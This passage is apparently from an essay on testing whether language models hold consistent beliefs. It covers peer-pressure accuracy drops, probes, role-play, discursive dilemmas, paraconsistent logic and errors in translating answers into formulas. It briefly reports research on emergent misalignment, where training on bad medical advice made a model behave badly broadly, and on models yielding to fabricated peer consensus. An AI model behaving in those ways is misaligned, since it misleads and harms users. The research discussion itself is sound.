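In a pilot for the study with one model, Qwen3-30B, the researchers selected 995 questions that the model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They then showed it made-up responses attributed to other AI agents, all confidently giving the same plausible but wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

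In the main tests, the researchers again used only questions that a model had always answered correctly. They ranked these by $S$ and compared the top and bottom 35 per cent. Here are the results of the social-pressure tests with a single interfering message, which was either a wrong answer from another agent or a true but distracting remark about a wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy under pressure, lowest 35% by $S$ | Accuracy under pressure, highest 35% by $S$ |
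|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

These drops are much smaller than in the pilot. Even when all the other agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B was still about 62 per cent accurate on the low-scoring facts and 81 per cent on the high-scoring ones. All four models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect could be quite different in today's leading systems.

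The gap between the two columns is consistent, but it doesn't show that knowing the neighbouring facts protects an answer, because the high-scoring facts were also better known and easier. The researchers had a language model rate how well known each fact was from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for the high-scoring group and 4 for the low-scoring one. A famous fact probably appears many more times in a model's training data, which could explain both why the model knows the neighbouring facts and why it keeps its answer under pressure.

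In the version of the test where the other agents gave wrong answers, the prompt told the model to give its own best answer based on its training, so it was not supposed to defer to them. Without that instruction, changing its answer might have been reasonable, since a person has some reason to reconsider when several well-informed colleagues disagree. Asking the model to reconsider its answer also helped, raising Qwen3-30B's accuracy in the low-scoring group from 70.8 to 83.5 per cent.

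Defenders of accuracy can accept all of this. The 33.8 per cent is itself an accuracy figure, and the researchers found the wrong answer about Waldo County by checking it against the world. On this view, the tester just has to check more questions, in the kinds of conversation where people will ask them. But the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited, and a correct answer in one doesn't guarantee a correct answer in another.

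## The case that there is no single belief set to test

Suppose a model tells one person that Ann is older than Ben and, in another conversation, tells someone else that Ben is older than Ann. A solver will report that the two claims can't both be true. A tester who calls this a contradiction in the model's beliefs also has to assume that both answers come from one believer, and sceptics reject that assumption. A library can own two biographies that give different birth dates for Ann without having contradictory beliefs about her.

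The sceptics' case is strongest for answers given in different conversations, roles and formats. A model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so it cannot compare its answers across them. It learned to write from texts by millions of people who disagree with one another. Users also ask it to speak as other people. If a model playing Charles Darwin says that light travels through an ether, and the same model tells a physics student that there is no ether, it has contradicted itself no more than an actor does by stepping out of character.

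Sceptics can agree that at least one of two conflicting claims is false, but they deny that the conflict gives anyone a reason to revise a belief. A person who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true has to give up at least one. But if two different speakers made the claims, one of them may be right and have nothing to revise.

### When a model ought to be consistent

*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that apply to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it.

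On their account, a language model's training determines which norms apply to it. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That text contradicts itself, so a model that matched it faithfully would too, and demanding consistency would go against what the model is supposed to do. People differ because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even if their evidence about it conflicts.

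Most models that people talk to have also gone through fine-tuning, a later stage of training that can reward truthful answers. Hofweber and his co-authors argue that this can give a model's internal states a new aim, which is to be true. Contradictory beliefs can't all achieve that aim, so the norm of consistency now applies. They raise the objection that human raters can reward only what they think is true, but leave it open, noting that similar doubts arise about how human perception connects people to the truth.

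For most chatbots, this argument counts against the sceptics, but it also makes test results harder to interpret. A fine-tuned model still has the aim of pre-training as well as the aim of truth, so conflicting answers may mean that it failed to be consistent or that it succeeded in reproducing the disagreements in its training text. The paper suggests separating these explanations by training models on text with a known amount of contradiction. In early work of this kind, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text. The team took this as largely supporting the idea that rational norms affect models. A sceptic could reply that a model that only copied its sources would do the same.

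### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give less weight to the aim of pre-training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than for true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. A model trained only to predict text might keep track of which statements are true for the same reason. Hofweber and his co-authors could grant this and still say that such a state isn't a belief, because being false would not by itself make it defective. The disagreement is about whether a belief is defined by its purpose or by what it does.

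Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs inside the model, since a tester can't learn much by offering bets to a system that has no use for money. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that reads the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. They propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief:

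- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, are no use here.
- Coherence: the readings are roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the model works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
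- Use: the model relies on the representation when it decides what to write. Suppose a researcher alters the model's activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence of use.

A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so on this view there may be no sharp line between having a belief set and not having one.

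Uniformity matters most for the sceptics' argument. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negative sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate once they added negated sentences. The model may track truth in several separate ways, or those probes may have picked up something else, such as whether a sentence is commonly believed. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model which tracked truth in separate ways would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also expect that better methods may find more uniformity than simple probes have.

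### Beliefs in separate fragments

Even one person's beliefs may not form a single set. The philosopher David Lewis's 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators* proposes that inconsistent beliefs can belong to separate fragments, each of them consistent. Lewis himself used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. He relied on different fragments in different situations and never on all his beliefs at once.

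On Lewis's account, someone can believe $p$ in one fragment and $q$ in another without believing "$p$ and $q$" in any fragment. So Lewis gives up agglomeration, as Kyburg does in the lottery case. Kyburg's reason is that small doubts add up, but Lewis had no particular doubt about the street or the railway and just hadn't put his beliefs about them together.

A language model might likewise draw on a different fragment for each role or type of conversation. A solver would then be the right test for the answers within one fragment, but not for all the model's answers combined. When Lewis put his beliefs together, he changed them and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west. A model may also detect a conflict when both claims appear in one conversation, but as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a standard model starts each new conversation in the same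 state as before. The conflict will therefore remain unless the model's developers retrain it or store the correction somewhere.

### A majority of consistent authors

Separate fragments are one way for inconsistent answers to arise without anyone holding an inconsistent view. Another is majority voting, which can turn three possible rankings of Ann, Ben and Cal into an impossible one. The same thing can happen when three authors write about a treaty:

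| | The treaty was secret | The treaty was broken | The treaty was secret and was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | yes | yes | yes |
| Second author | yes | no | no |
| Third author | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author is consistent, but a majority says that the treaty was secret, a majority says that it was broken, and a majority says that it was not both. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It requires a set of at least three claims that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. If a majority accepts a claim, a majority rejects its negation, so a test that only paired claims with their negations could never detect the problem.

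In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) argue that language models may become inconsistent in this way. A model learns to match its training text, so its confidence in a sentence should roughly reflect how often the text presents that sentence as true. To test this, they trained small models on texts by simulated authors who were each consistent, as in their work on probabilistic coherence. The models' confidence roughly followed the share of authors who held each view, especially when few authors withheld judgement. Contradictions were about as frequent and severe in the models' beliefs as in the authors' collective verdicts.

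A probability test and a solver can give different results. In the treaty example, the shares of authors who accept the three claims are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These shares are coherent as credences because they follow from giving each author's version of events a probability of 1/3. The contradiction appears only when we turn the shares into yes-or-no answers. So a model that reported the shares would pass the probability test, and a model that reported the majority view on each claim would fail the solver's test, although both had learned the same thing from the same authors.

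However, most of Betz and Richardson's models were overconfident at first, instead of just reporting the shares. If a model raised 2/3 to 0.9 and lowered 1/3 to 0.1, it would also be incoherent. It would have a doubt of 0.1 about each of three claims that can't all be true: the treaty was secret, it was broken, and it was not both. Coherent doubts about three such claims would add up to at least 1, but these add up to only 0.3.

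Betz and Richardson leave open how many of the contradictions in large models arise in this way, since their artificial language was far simpler than English. They mention a real model, XLM-RoBERTa, whose answers put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. These answers have the form of a discursive dilemma, but they could also be three ordinary guesses. Training on their own text made the small models more consistent, so a model that starts by combining many people's opinions might still become more like a single believer.

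### Two credences in one claim

Voting combines the authors' views into one answer, but a model can also answer as one author or another depending on how a question is worded. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a perfect imitator would do this. The paper is a single-author preprint, but this proof is short and easy to check.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages about Ann and Ben, 500 by each of two authors. The first author always says that Ann is older than Ben, and the second always says that she isn't. The first writes 400 passages formally and 100 casually, while the second writes 100 formally and 400 casually. Of the 500 formal passages, 400 therefore say that Ann is older, so a model that has learned the text perfectly gives that claim a credence of 0.8 when the prompt is formal and 0.2 when it is casual.

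In general, let $\rho$ measure how closely style is linked to authorship, with 0 meaning no link and 1 a perfect one. If each author uses their preferred style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, the two credences are

$$q_{\text{formal}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad q_{\text{casual}} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.6. A bettor can buy a ticket on the claim at the casual price of 0.2, sell one at the formal price of 0.8, and keep the difference of 0.6 whatever the two ages are. Dragonevskiy therefore gives the guaranteed profit as $\rho$. The earlier Dutch-book score limits the total stake to one ticket, and this bettor trades two, so the score is $\rho/2$, or 0.3. Each credence would also have to move by 0.3 for the two to meet at 0.5.

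More training text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would only learn the 0.8 and the 0.2 more precisely. Dragonevskiy argues for changing the training objective, which never compares a model's answers about the same claim in different contexts. He has trained small models with an added penalty for differences between those answers.

One objection is that the model has done nothing wrong, because a formal style in the training text is evidence that the first author is writing, and a good predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that this evidence no longer applies when people use the model. Someone who asks a formal question has chosen to write formally, and that choice has no bearing on Ann's age. He therefore uses "defect" to mean a mismatch between imitating a text and answering questions, not an error in the model's reasoning about the text.

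The reply is convincing if the purpose is to learn about Ann. In the training text, style was evidence about what came next, but not about her age unless the first author was also better informed. This also helps the sceptics, because the imitator's 0.8 and 0.2 are then correct predictions about two authors, and neither has to be the model's own credence in the claim. Dragonevskiy requires the two numbers to agree only if the people deploying the model have declared the two prompts equivalent in meaning, so the demand for a single credence comes from how they intend to use the model. Real chatbots have also had training beyond imitation, and the theorem does not show how much of the difference between the two numbers remains after it.

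### A secret that keeps changing

The arguments so far are about what a model might do. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps to one hidden choice within a single conversation. The researchers gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and told it to pick one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had picked, so that the question could not influence later answers in the main game.

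Here is how often the named target changed from one turn to the next:

| Model | Ten numbers | Ten things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

For these models, the target changed at least once in 95 to 100 per cent of the games. Yet GPT-4o's answers in the main games never contradicted one another, according to the language model that judged them. This is possible because several targets can fit the same answers. If a model's only answer so far is that its number is above 50, it can switch from 58 to 81 without making that answer false. A solver would find a target that fits all the answers and return "satisfiable", even though the model had not kept the same target throughout.

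Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its target. In the number game, it then changed its target on 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent. But its answers still contradicted each other in every game, so keeping its target more consistently did not make this model use it properly.

The results support the sceptics' view that a consistent series of answers need not come from one stable state, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs. Nothing in the world determines which number a model should pick, and the conversation never mentions the choice, so little keeps that choice stable. A fact such as the capital of France appears often in training text, and a model could easily be stable about that while being unable to keep a secret number. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

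### Does a model believe what its character says?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studies role-play, where the sceptics' argument seems most natural. The researchers had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of people from the past. For each character, they wrote false statements on the same topics, some that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and some that the character would have rejected.

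They then measured the models in two ways. A probe scored how true each statement seemed to the model internally, on a scale where 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The team also put a statement into the model's mouth, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it defended the statement. A further test checked whether it relied on the statement when answering a related question. The results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training were:

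| Training | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged | Relied on in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper character training also taught the model to describe itself as the character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more generally. The figures in the last row are not for historical characters. The probe result in that row is for statements such as denials of historical atrocities, and the other two figures cover a wider range.

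After the lightest training, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but it defended only 14 per cent of the false statements that the character would have accepted, compared with 65 per cent of the true ones. Instructions in the prompt also produced convincing characters with little change inside the model.

This evidence suggests that the model has a view of its own, which stays much the same while it plays Darwin. That supports the claim that a conflict between Darwin's answers and the model's usual ones need not be a conflict in the model's beliefs. But it also weakens the case that there is no belief set to test, because a tester could leave out the answers given in character and test the rest. Deeper training makes this harder, because the character's views begin to replace the model's.

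Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may detect how plausible or likely a sentence is instead of whether the model believes it. Probe scores did agree to some extent with the model's defence rate, which was about 7 per cent for statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent for those one standard deviation above.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

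If a model's answers in different formats came from unrelated sources, it should be hard to predict one answer from another. Smolin and Wilder tested this on three kinds of cases: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and gave a model 16 prompts per case. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

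The researchers assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

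This is good evidence against the idea that a model has a different set of beliefs for each format, at least in the most capable models. It doesn't show that a model's credences are exactly the same across formats, because concordance depends only on their order. Suppose a model gives three patients probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when asked directly, but bets as if they were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The order is the same, so concordance is perfect, but a bettor could profit from the differences. Smolin and Wilder found systematic differences between equivalent decisions in weaker models, though these had largely disappeared in the strongest ones.

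The study also leaves some of the sceptics' argument untested. The 16 prompts changed the task but never asked the model to play a different role. Each hidden number concerned only one case, so the results don't show whether a model's beliefs about different cases could all be true together.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. The same model can therefore reach different credences from the same information in different conversations. It may sometimes be more useful to ascribe beliefs to a model together with the text in its context than to the model alone.

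In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) offer evidence from inside the models for a single belief system. They used probes on 12 models to estimate the probabilities of statements such as "Oslo is in Norway" and of conditional statements linking two claims. For each pair of claims, they calculated how much the estimates would have to change to be coherent under a version of probability theory that also allows a statement to be neither true nor false. The median change was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

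They also measured how well each belief held up when combined with other claims that the model did not reject. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. In 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, fragile beliefs moved more on average under a user's repeated challenges than more stable beliefs held with equal confidence. This pattern is easier to explain if a model's beliefs are connected.

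The near-coherence is weaker evidence for a single belief set than it seems. Dies and colleagues trained the probes on correctly labeled statements, and correct labels are consistent with each other, so some of the coherence may come from the probes. They also checked claims only two at a time, which can miss conflicts among three or more.

### Testing one role at a time

A tester who takes the sceptics seriously can still test whether a model's stated beliefs can all be true together within a fixed role and context. The tester would use one version of the model, one set of instructions, one role and one question format, and ask every question from the same starting point. Andrews suggests giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, which does part of this. If the model gives the three incompatible answers about Ann, Ben and Cal under these conditions, nobody can explain the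 conflict by saying it was playing three different people.

A test result applies only to the setup in which the model was tested, so a model could pass as a doctor's assistant and fail as a history tutor. The tester can also compare setups, but has to say which ones should produce the same answers. Formal and casual versions of the same medical question should get the same answer, while an instruction to play Darwin is a good reason for the answer to differ.

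Holding the role fixed can also hide a problem that matters to users. If a patient asks about a dose on Monday and again on Friday and gets two incompatible answers, the patient still has to choose between them, even if they came from different believers. Testing across conversations is therefore a reasonable check on the product, whether or not it reveals a contradiction in anyone's beliefs.

### Reasoning from contradictory answers

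Another response is to accept the contradictions and limit what can be inferred from them. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a program has accepted both "Ann is older than Ben" and "Ann is not older than Ben". From the first claim it can infer "Ann is older than Ben, or Paris is in Italy", since an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second claim rules out the first part, so the program concludes that Paris is in Italy. The same steps would prove any other statement, so one conflict about two people's ages would make a whole database useless for reasoning.

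A logic that blocks this is called paraconsistent. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, connect such a logic to a language model. Instead of asking once whether a claim is true, they ask the model whether it can verify the claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. There are four main outcomes:

| Verified | Refuted | What the program records |
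|---|---|---|
| yes | no | support for the claim |
| no | yes | support for its negation |
| yes | yes | conflicting support |
| no | no | no support either way |

A third value covers cases where the model fails to give a usable answer. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The date fits the history of European exploration, but Norse explorers and indigenous peoples were there earlier.

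To see how this keeps a contradiction from spreading, suppose the model both verifies and refutes "Ann is older than Ben", and refutes but does not verify "Paris is in Italy". Negation swaps the two verdicts, so "Ann is not older than Ben" also counts as verified. "Ann is older than Ben, or Paris is in Italy" counts as verified because its first part does. But the program can no longer conclude that Paris is in Italy, because the model has verified both the first part and its denial, so the denial doesn't rule the first part out.

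Allen and colleagues prove that adding a language model preserves the soundness and completeness of their chosen logic. The program can derive a conclusion from some premises exactly when the conclusion follows from them in that logic. This holds whatever verdicts the model gives, so it doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are correct. Their experiments tested only the model's verdicts on single statements, not longer chains of reasoning, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks.

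The proof also requires each claim to keep the same verdict throughout. A model might answer differently the next time, so the program stores the model's first verdict on each claim and reuses it. In effect, the program builds the single, stable set of answers that the sceptics say the model lacks.

A paraconsistent logic gives up some useful inferences. People rightly conclude that the keys are in the kitchen from "the keys are in the car or in the kitchen" and "they are not in the car", but a paraconsistent logic has to restrict this step. Lewis's fragments allow every classical inference within a fragment, but they don't allow a conclusion that needs one premise from each of two fragments, even when both premises are true.

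## What a formal verdict depends on

A paraconsistent logic limits what can be inferred from a contradiction, but someone first has to establish that there is one. A solver's verdict applies to a list of formulas that a tester translated from the model's answers. The tester also chose which answers to include and added rules to connect the formulas. A critic can therefore ask whether the verdict reflects the model's beliefs or the tester's choices.

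### From sentences to formulas

Suppose a model affirms "Someone was always at home on Monday" and "Nobody stayed at home all day on Monday". Let $H(x,t)$ mean that person $x$ was at home at time $t$. The first sentence could then be either of two formulas:

$$\exists x\,\forall t\; H(x,t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \forall t\,\exists x\; H(x,t).$$

The formula on the left means that one particular person never went out, which contradicts the model's second claim. The formula on the right means that the house was never empty, so both claims are true if the family took turns staying home. The English sentence doesn't determine which formula is correct, so the translator has to choose.

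Vague words cause a different problem. Most people would accept that a man of 190 centimetres is tall, that a man of 160 centimetres is not, and that if a man is tall, so is a man one millimetre shorter. But applying the last claim 300 times, starting from 190 centimetres, implies that a man of 160 centimetres is tall, so the three claims can't all be true. Defining "tall" as at least 180 centimetres would make only the last claim false, but the model's statements don't include a cut-off. Philosophers have argued about this puzzle, the sorites paradox, since antiquity.

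General statements such as "birds fly" usually allow exceptions. Translating this one as "every bird flies" creates a conflict with "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" if the belief set also includes "penguins exist". Translating it as "birds normally fly" avoids the conflict. BeliefBank handled such cases by letting the solver break a rule and take a penalty for it.

Ordinary answers also leave out times and circumstances. If a model outputs "Ann is 30" in March and "Ann is 31" in June, both answers may be true. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at about 93 degrees at 2,000 metres. A translator who drops the date or the altitude turns two true statements into a contradiction.

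Scientific findings often depend on such unstated conditions. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, point out that one paper can report that a drug raises the level of a protein while another reports that the drug lowers it, and they can both be right if the doses or tissues differed. They tested how well models handle such apparent contradictions with 48 puzzles about 12 laboratories. In some laboratories, a copying accident had reversed every result, so that increases appeared as decreases. When two laboratories ran the same experiment, matching results meant that the accident had affected both or neither, and opposite results meant that it had affected exactly one.

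Each puzzle had 22 such constraints, plus the known status of two laboratories, and no answer satisfied all 24. The best answer satisfied 23, a rival satisfied 22, and every other answer satisfied at most 21. Here is how often the models found the best answer:

| How the researchers presented the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal constraints | 90% | 96% |
| Laboratory reports, rival answer fits expected biology better | 65% | 27% |
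| Laboratory reports, biology favours neither answer | 77% | 79% |
| Reports favouring the rival, with a request to formalise them | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that the experiments were paired | 85% | 92% |

The underlying constraints were the same in every row. When the rival fitted expected biology better, Claude Opus 5 chose it in 71 per cent of cases. Adding the sentence about paired experiments more than doubled its success rate, which suggests that it mainly struggled to work out which reports to compare. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they saw only final answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, neither removing the biological preference nor adding that sentence made a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had also helped to write the biology, and nobody had independently checked which results were the expected ones. Still, the experiment gives testers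 a reason for caution when a language model does the translating, because the model's expectations about the subject may influence which formulas it writes.

### Small errors across many claims

About 93 per cent of the translations that Salla and colleagues checked by hand in the case-file study were correct, ranging from 91 to 95 per cent across the four types of case. If each claim has a 0.93 chance of a correct translation and errors are independent, the chance that 20 claims are all correct is

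$$0.93^{20} \approx 0.23.$$

For five claims, about the size of a typical set in that study, the chance of translating them all correctly is 70 per cent. For 50 claims it is less than 3 per cent. To get all 20 claims right 95 per cent of the time, a translator would need to be about 99.7 per cent accurate on each claim. Real errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, which would make fully correct sets more common than these figures suggest.

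A single translation error can create a contradiction or hide one. Suppose a model outputs three claims: Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is younger than Ann. These can all be true. If the translator swaps the names in the last claim and writes "Cal is younger than Ann" as "Ann is younger than Cal", the solver finds a contradiction that isn't in the original claims. If the model's last claim had been that Cal is older than Ann, the same swap would make the solver miss a real contradiction. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) puts swapped names first on a checklist of translation errors, ahead of reversed implications, misplaced negations and wrong numbers. A judge using the checklist has to quote the words that a formula represents before passing or failing the formula.

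Some errors can change the verdict in only one direction. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes translations that use "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated relations. This can hide a conflict but never create one, because any world that fits the correct formulas also fits the faulty ones if both words stand for the same relation. Leaving out a premise can also only hide conflicts. Treating two people called Ann as one person, or inventing a premise, can only create them.

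Salla and colleagues acknowledge that faulty translations can produce false verdicts of both kinds. But they also write that every faulty translation in their sample led to a result of "unknown", and so did no harm. This seems to conflict with three of the eight faulty cases, where the translation left out something that the answer implied. A solver will normally process a formula with such an omission without any sign of a problem.

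False alarms matter most when real contradictions are rare. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 belief sets, 10 of which contain a real contradiction, and translation errors create a conflict in 5 per cent of the others. If the solver also detects all 10 real contradictions, it will report about 60 conflicts, about 50 of which will come from translation errors.

People can check either verdict against the original sentences. If a solver finds a conflict among three claims, the tester has to check only those three translations and the rules that connect them. If it finds a satisfying world, the tester can check whether the model's own sentences are true in that world. This second check takes longer for a large set of claims, but it doesn't require reading formulas.

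Checking that a translation preserves meaning takes more than a second machine check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses Meta's claim to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 statements verified by Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formula, but not that the formula means what the textbook says, and the paper judges that Meta's translations failed to preserve the meaning. It argues that a faithful translator must sometimes refuse to translate. A translator of stated beliefs could likewise refuse an ambiguous sentence such as "Someone was always at home" and let the tester ask the model which reading it accepts.

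Even the answer keys for such translations contain mistakes. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found significant errors in two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of three models by 11 to 23 percentage points, which means many of the translations marked wrong had been correct.

### Which rules to add

Even a perfect translation leaves the tester to choose the background assumptions. Suppose a model affirms that Ann and Ben are twins, that Ann was born in 2019, and that Ben was born in 2020. The verdict depends on what the tester adds:

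| Background assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | satisfiable |
| Twins have the same mother | satisfiable |
| Twins have the same mother and are born in the same year | unsatisfiable |
| Twins have the same mother and are born less than six months apart | satisfiable |

The rule in the third row is true of nearly all twins, but some pairs are born on either side of midnight on New Year's Eve. A tester who used this rule would therefore blame the model for the tester's own false belief. The verdict changed back in the last row because a weaker rule replaced the false one.

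Leaving out a rule can be just as misleading. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a small model to reason with the help of a solver. In one case, the model answered "uncertain" because its premises didn't state that no rabbit is a turtle, and a solver can't use that fact until someone writes it down. A tester who leaves out such obvious rules will pass absurd belief sets as consistent.

Rules can also contradict one another, in which case every belief set fails. In another of the paper's cases, a model had twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. Adding the statement under test made them unsatisfiable, but so did adding its negation. The model then tested the premises alone and found they were already contradictory. Testers should likewise check their background assumptions for contradictions before they attribute one to a model's beliefs.

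Choosing rules is harder when the model itself rejects one. Suppose a model says that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann, but denies the rule that "older than" always carries over from one pair to the next. As in the round-table example, logic alone allows all four beliefs to be true. If the tester adds the rule anyway, the set becomes unsatisfiable, but it would be unsatisfiable even without the three age claims, because the model's denial contradicts the rule.

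The tester could use only rules that the model accepts, as REFLEX mostly did. Any conflict then shows that the model is wrong by its own standards. But a model could pass this test by rejecting sensible rules, much as it could pass the case-file test by answering "unknown" to everything. The tester could instead use only rules known to be true. A conflict then proves that at least one stated belief is false, even if the model rejects the rules. This works well for ages and distances, but undisputed rules are much harder to find in economics or history. A tester can also run both tests and report the verdicts separately.

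When a model denies a rule that is part of a word's meaning, it may be using the word in a different sense. The tester can check this by asking about particular cases. If the tester tells the model that Dan is older than Eve and Eve is older than Fay, and the model concludes that Dan is older than Fay, it is following the rule it denied. If it does this consistently, the denial is probably the mistake, and the tester has good reason to apply the rule to the model's other answers.

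*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* discusses when one answer commits a model to another. For example, a model that says Paris is the capital of France is committed to France being a sovereign country. But the paper doesn't define this relation, so people still have to judge what each answer commits a model to. The paper's consistency score also depends on a number the tester chooses, which controls how heavily a few conflicts count. If a tenth of a model's answers conflict with its other answers, the score is about 0.77 at the default setting, whereas subtracting that share from 1 would give 0.90.

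### Conflicts that partial checks miss

The tester must also decide how many beliefs to check together. Take $n$ people and write $P_1 > P_2$ for "$P_1$ is older than $P_2$". A model might make these $n$ claims:

$$P_1 > P_2, \quad P_2 > P_3, \quad \dots, \quad P_{n-1} > P_n, \quad P_n > P_1.$$

The claims can't all be true, because they form a loop. But if we remove any one claim, the rest order the people from oldest to youngest, and we can give them ages to match. Every smaller subset is therefore satisfiable. With 20 people, a tester could check every group of up to 19 claims and find no contradiction.

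Checking larger groups also quickly becomes impractical. A set of 1,000 beliefs contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three, more than 41 billion groups of four, and about $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ groups of 20.

Dragonevskiy ranks partial checks of credences by how many claims a bettor can combine. At level 2, the bettor can combine bets on up to two claims, such as a claim and its negation. Level 3 allows three claims, which is enough to test one application of the rule that if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C. The largest guaranteed profit never falls as the level rises, and it equals the full Dutch-book score once the bettor can use every claim. At any fixed level, the time needed grows only as a power of the number of claims, so the low levels are manageable.

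Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of five claims that form a loop, so they can't all be true together. Its credences in any four of them are coherent, because those four could be true or false in any combination. But for all five, coherence requires the doubts (1 minus each credence) to add up to at least 1, and they add up to only 0.5. A bettor can make a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit staked, but only by betting on all five claims (level 5). In a loop of ten such claims, the doubts add up to exactly 1, so the credences are coherent at every level. A solver that treated the ten claims as certain would still report a conflict.

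Asking more questions can make long conflicts easier to find. Suppose no two people are the same age, and the model answers who is older in every pair. If its answers contain any loop, they also contain a loop of three. To see why, suppose the shortest loop had more than three people. If the model's answers make the third person older than the first, the first three people form a loop. If they make the first older than the third, leaving out the second person gives a shorter loop. Either way, the original loop was not the shortest. For 20 people, checking the 1,140 groups of three is enough, but the model has to answer 190 questions instead of 20. Lin and colleagues asked about every pair when they tested whether models could put events in order.

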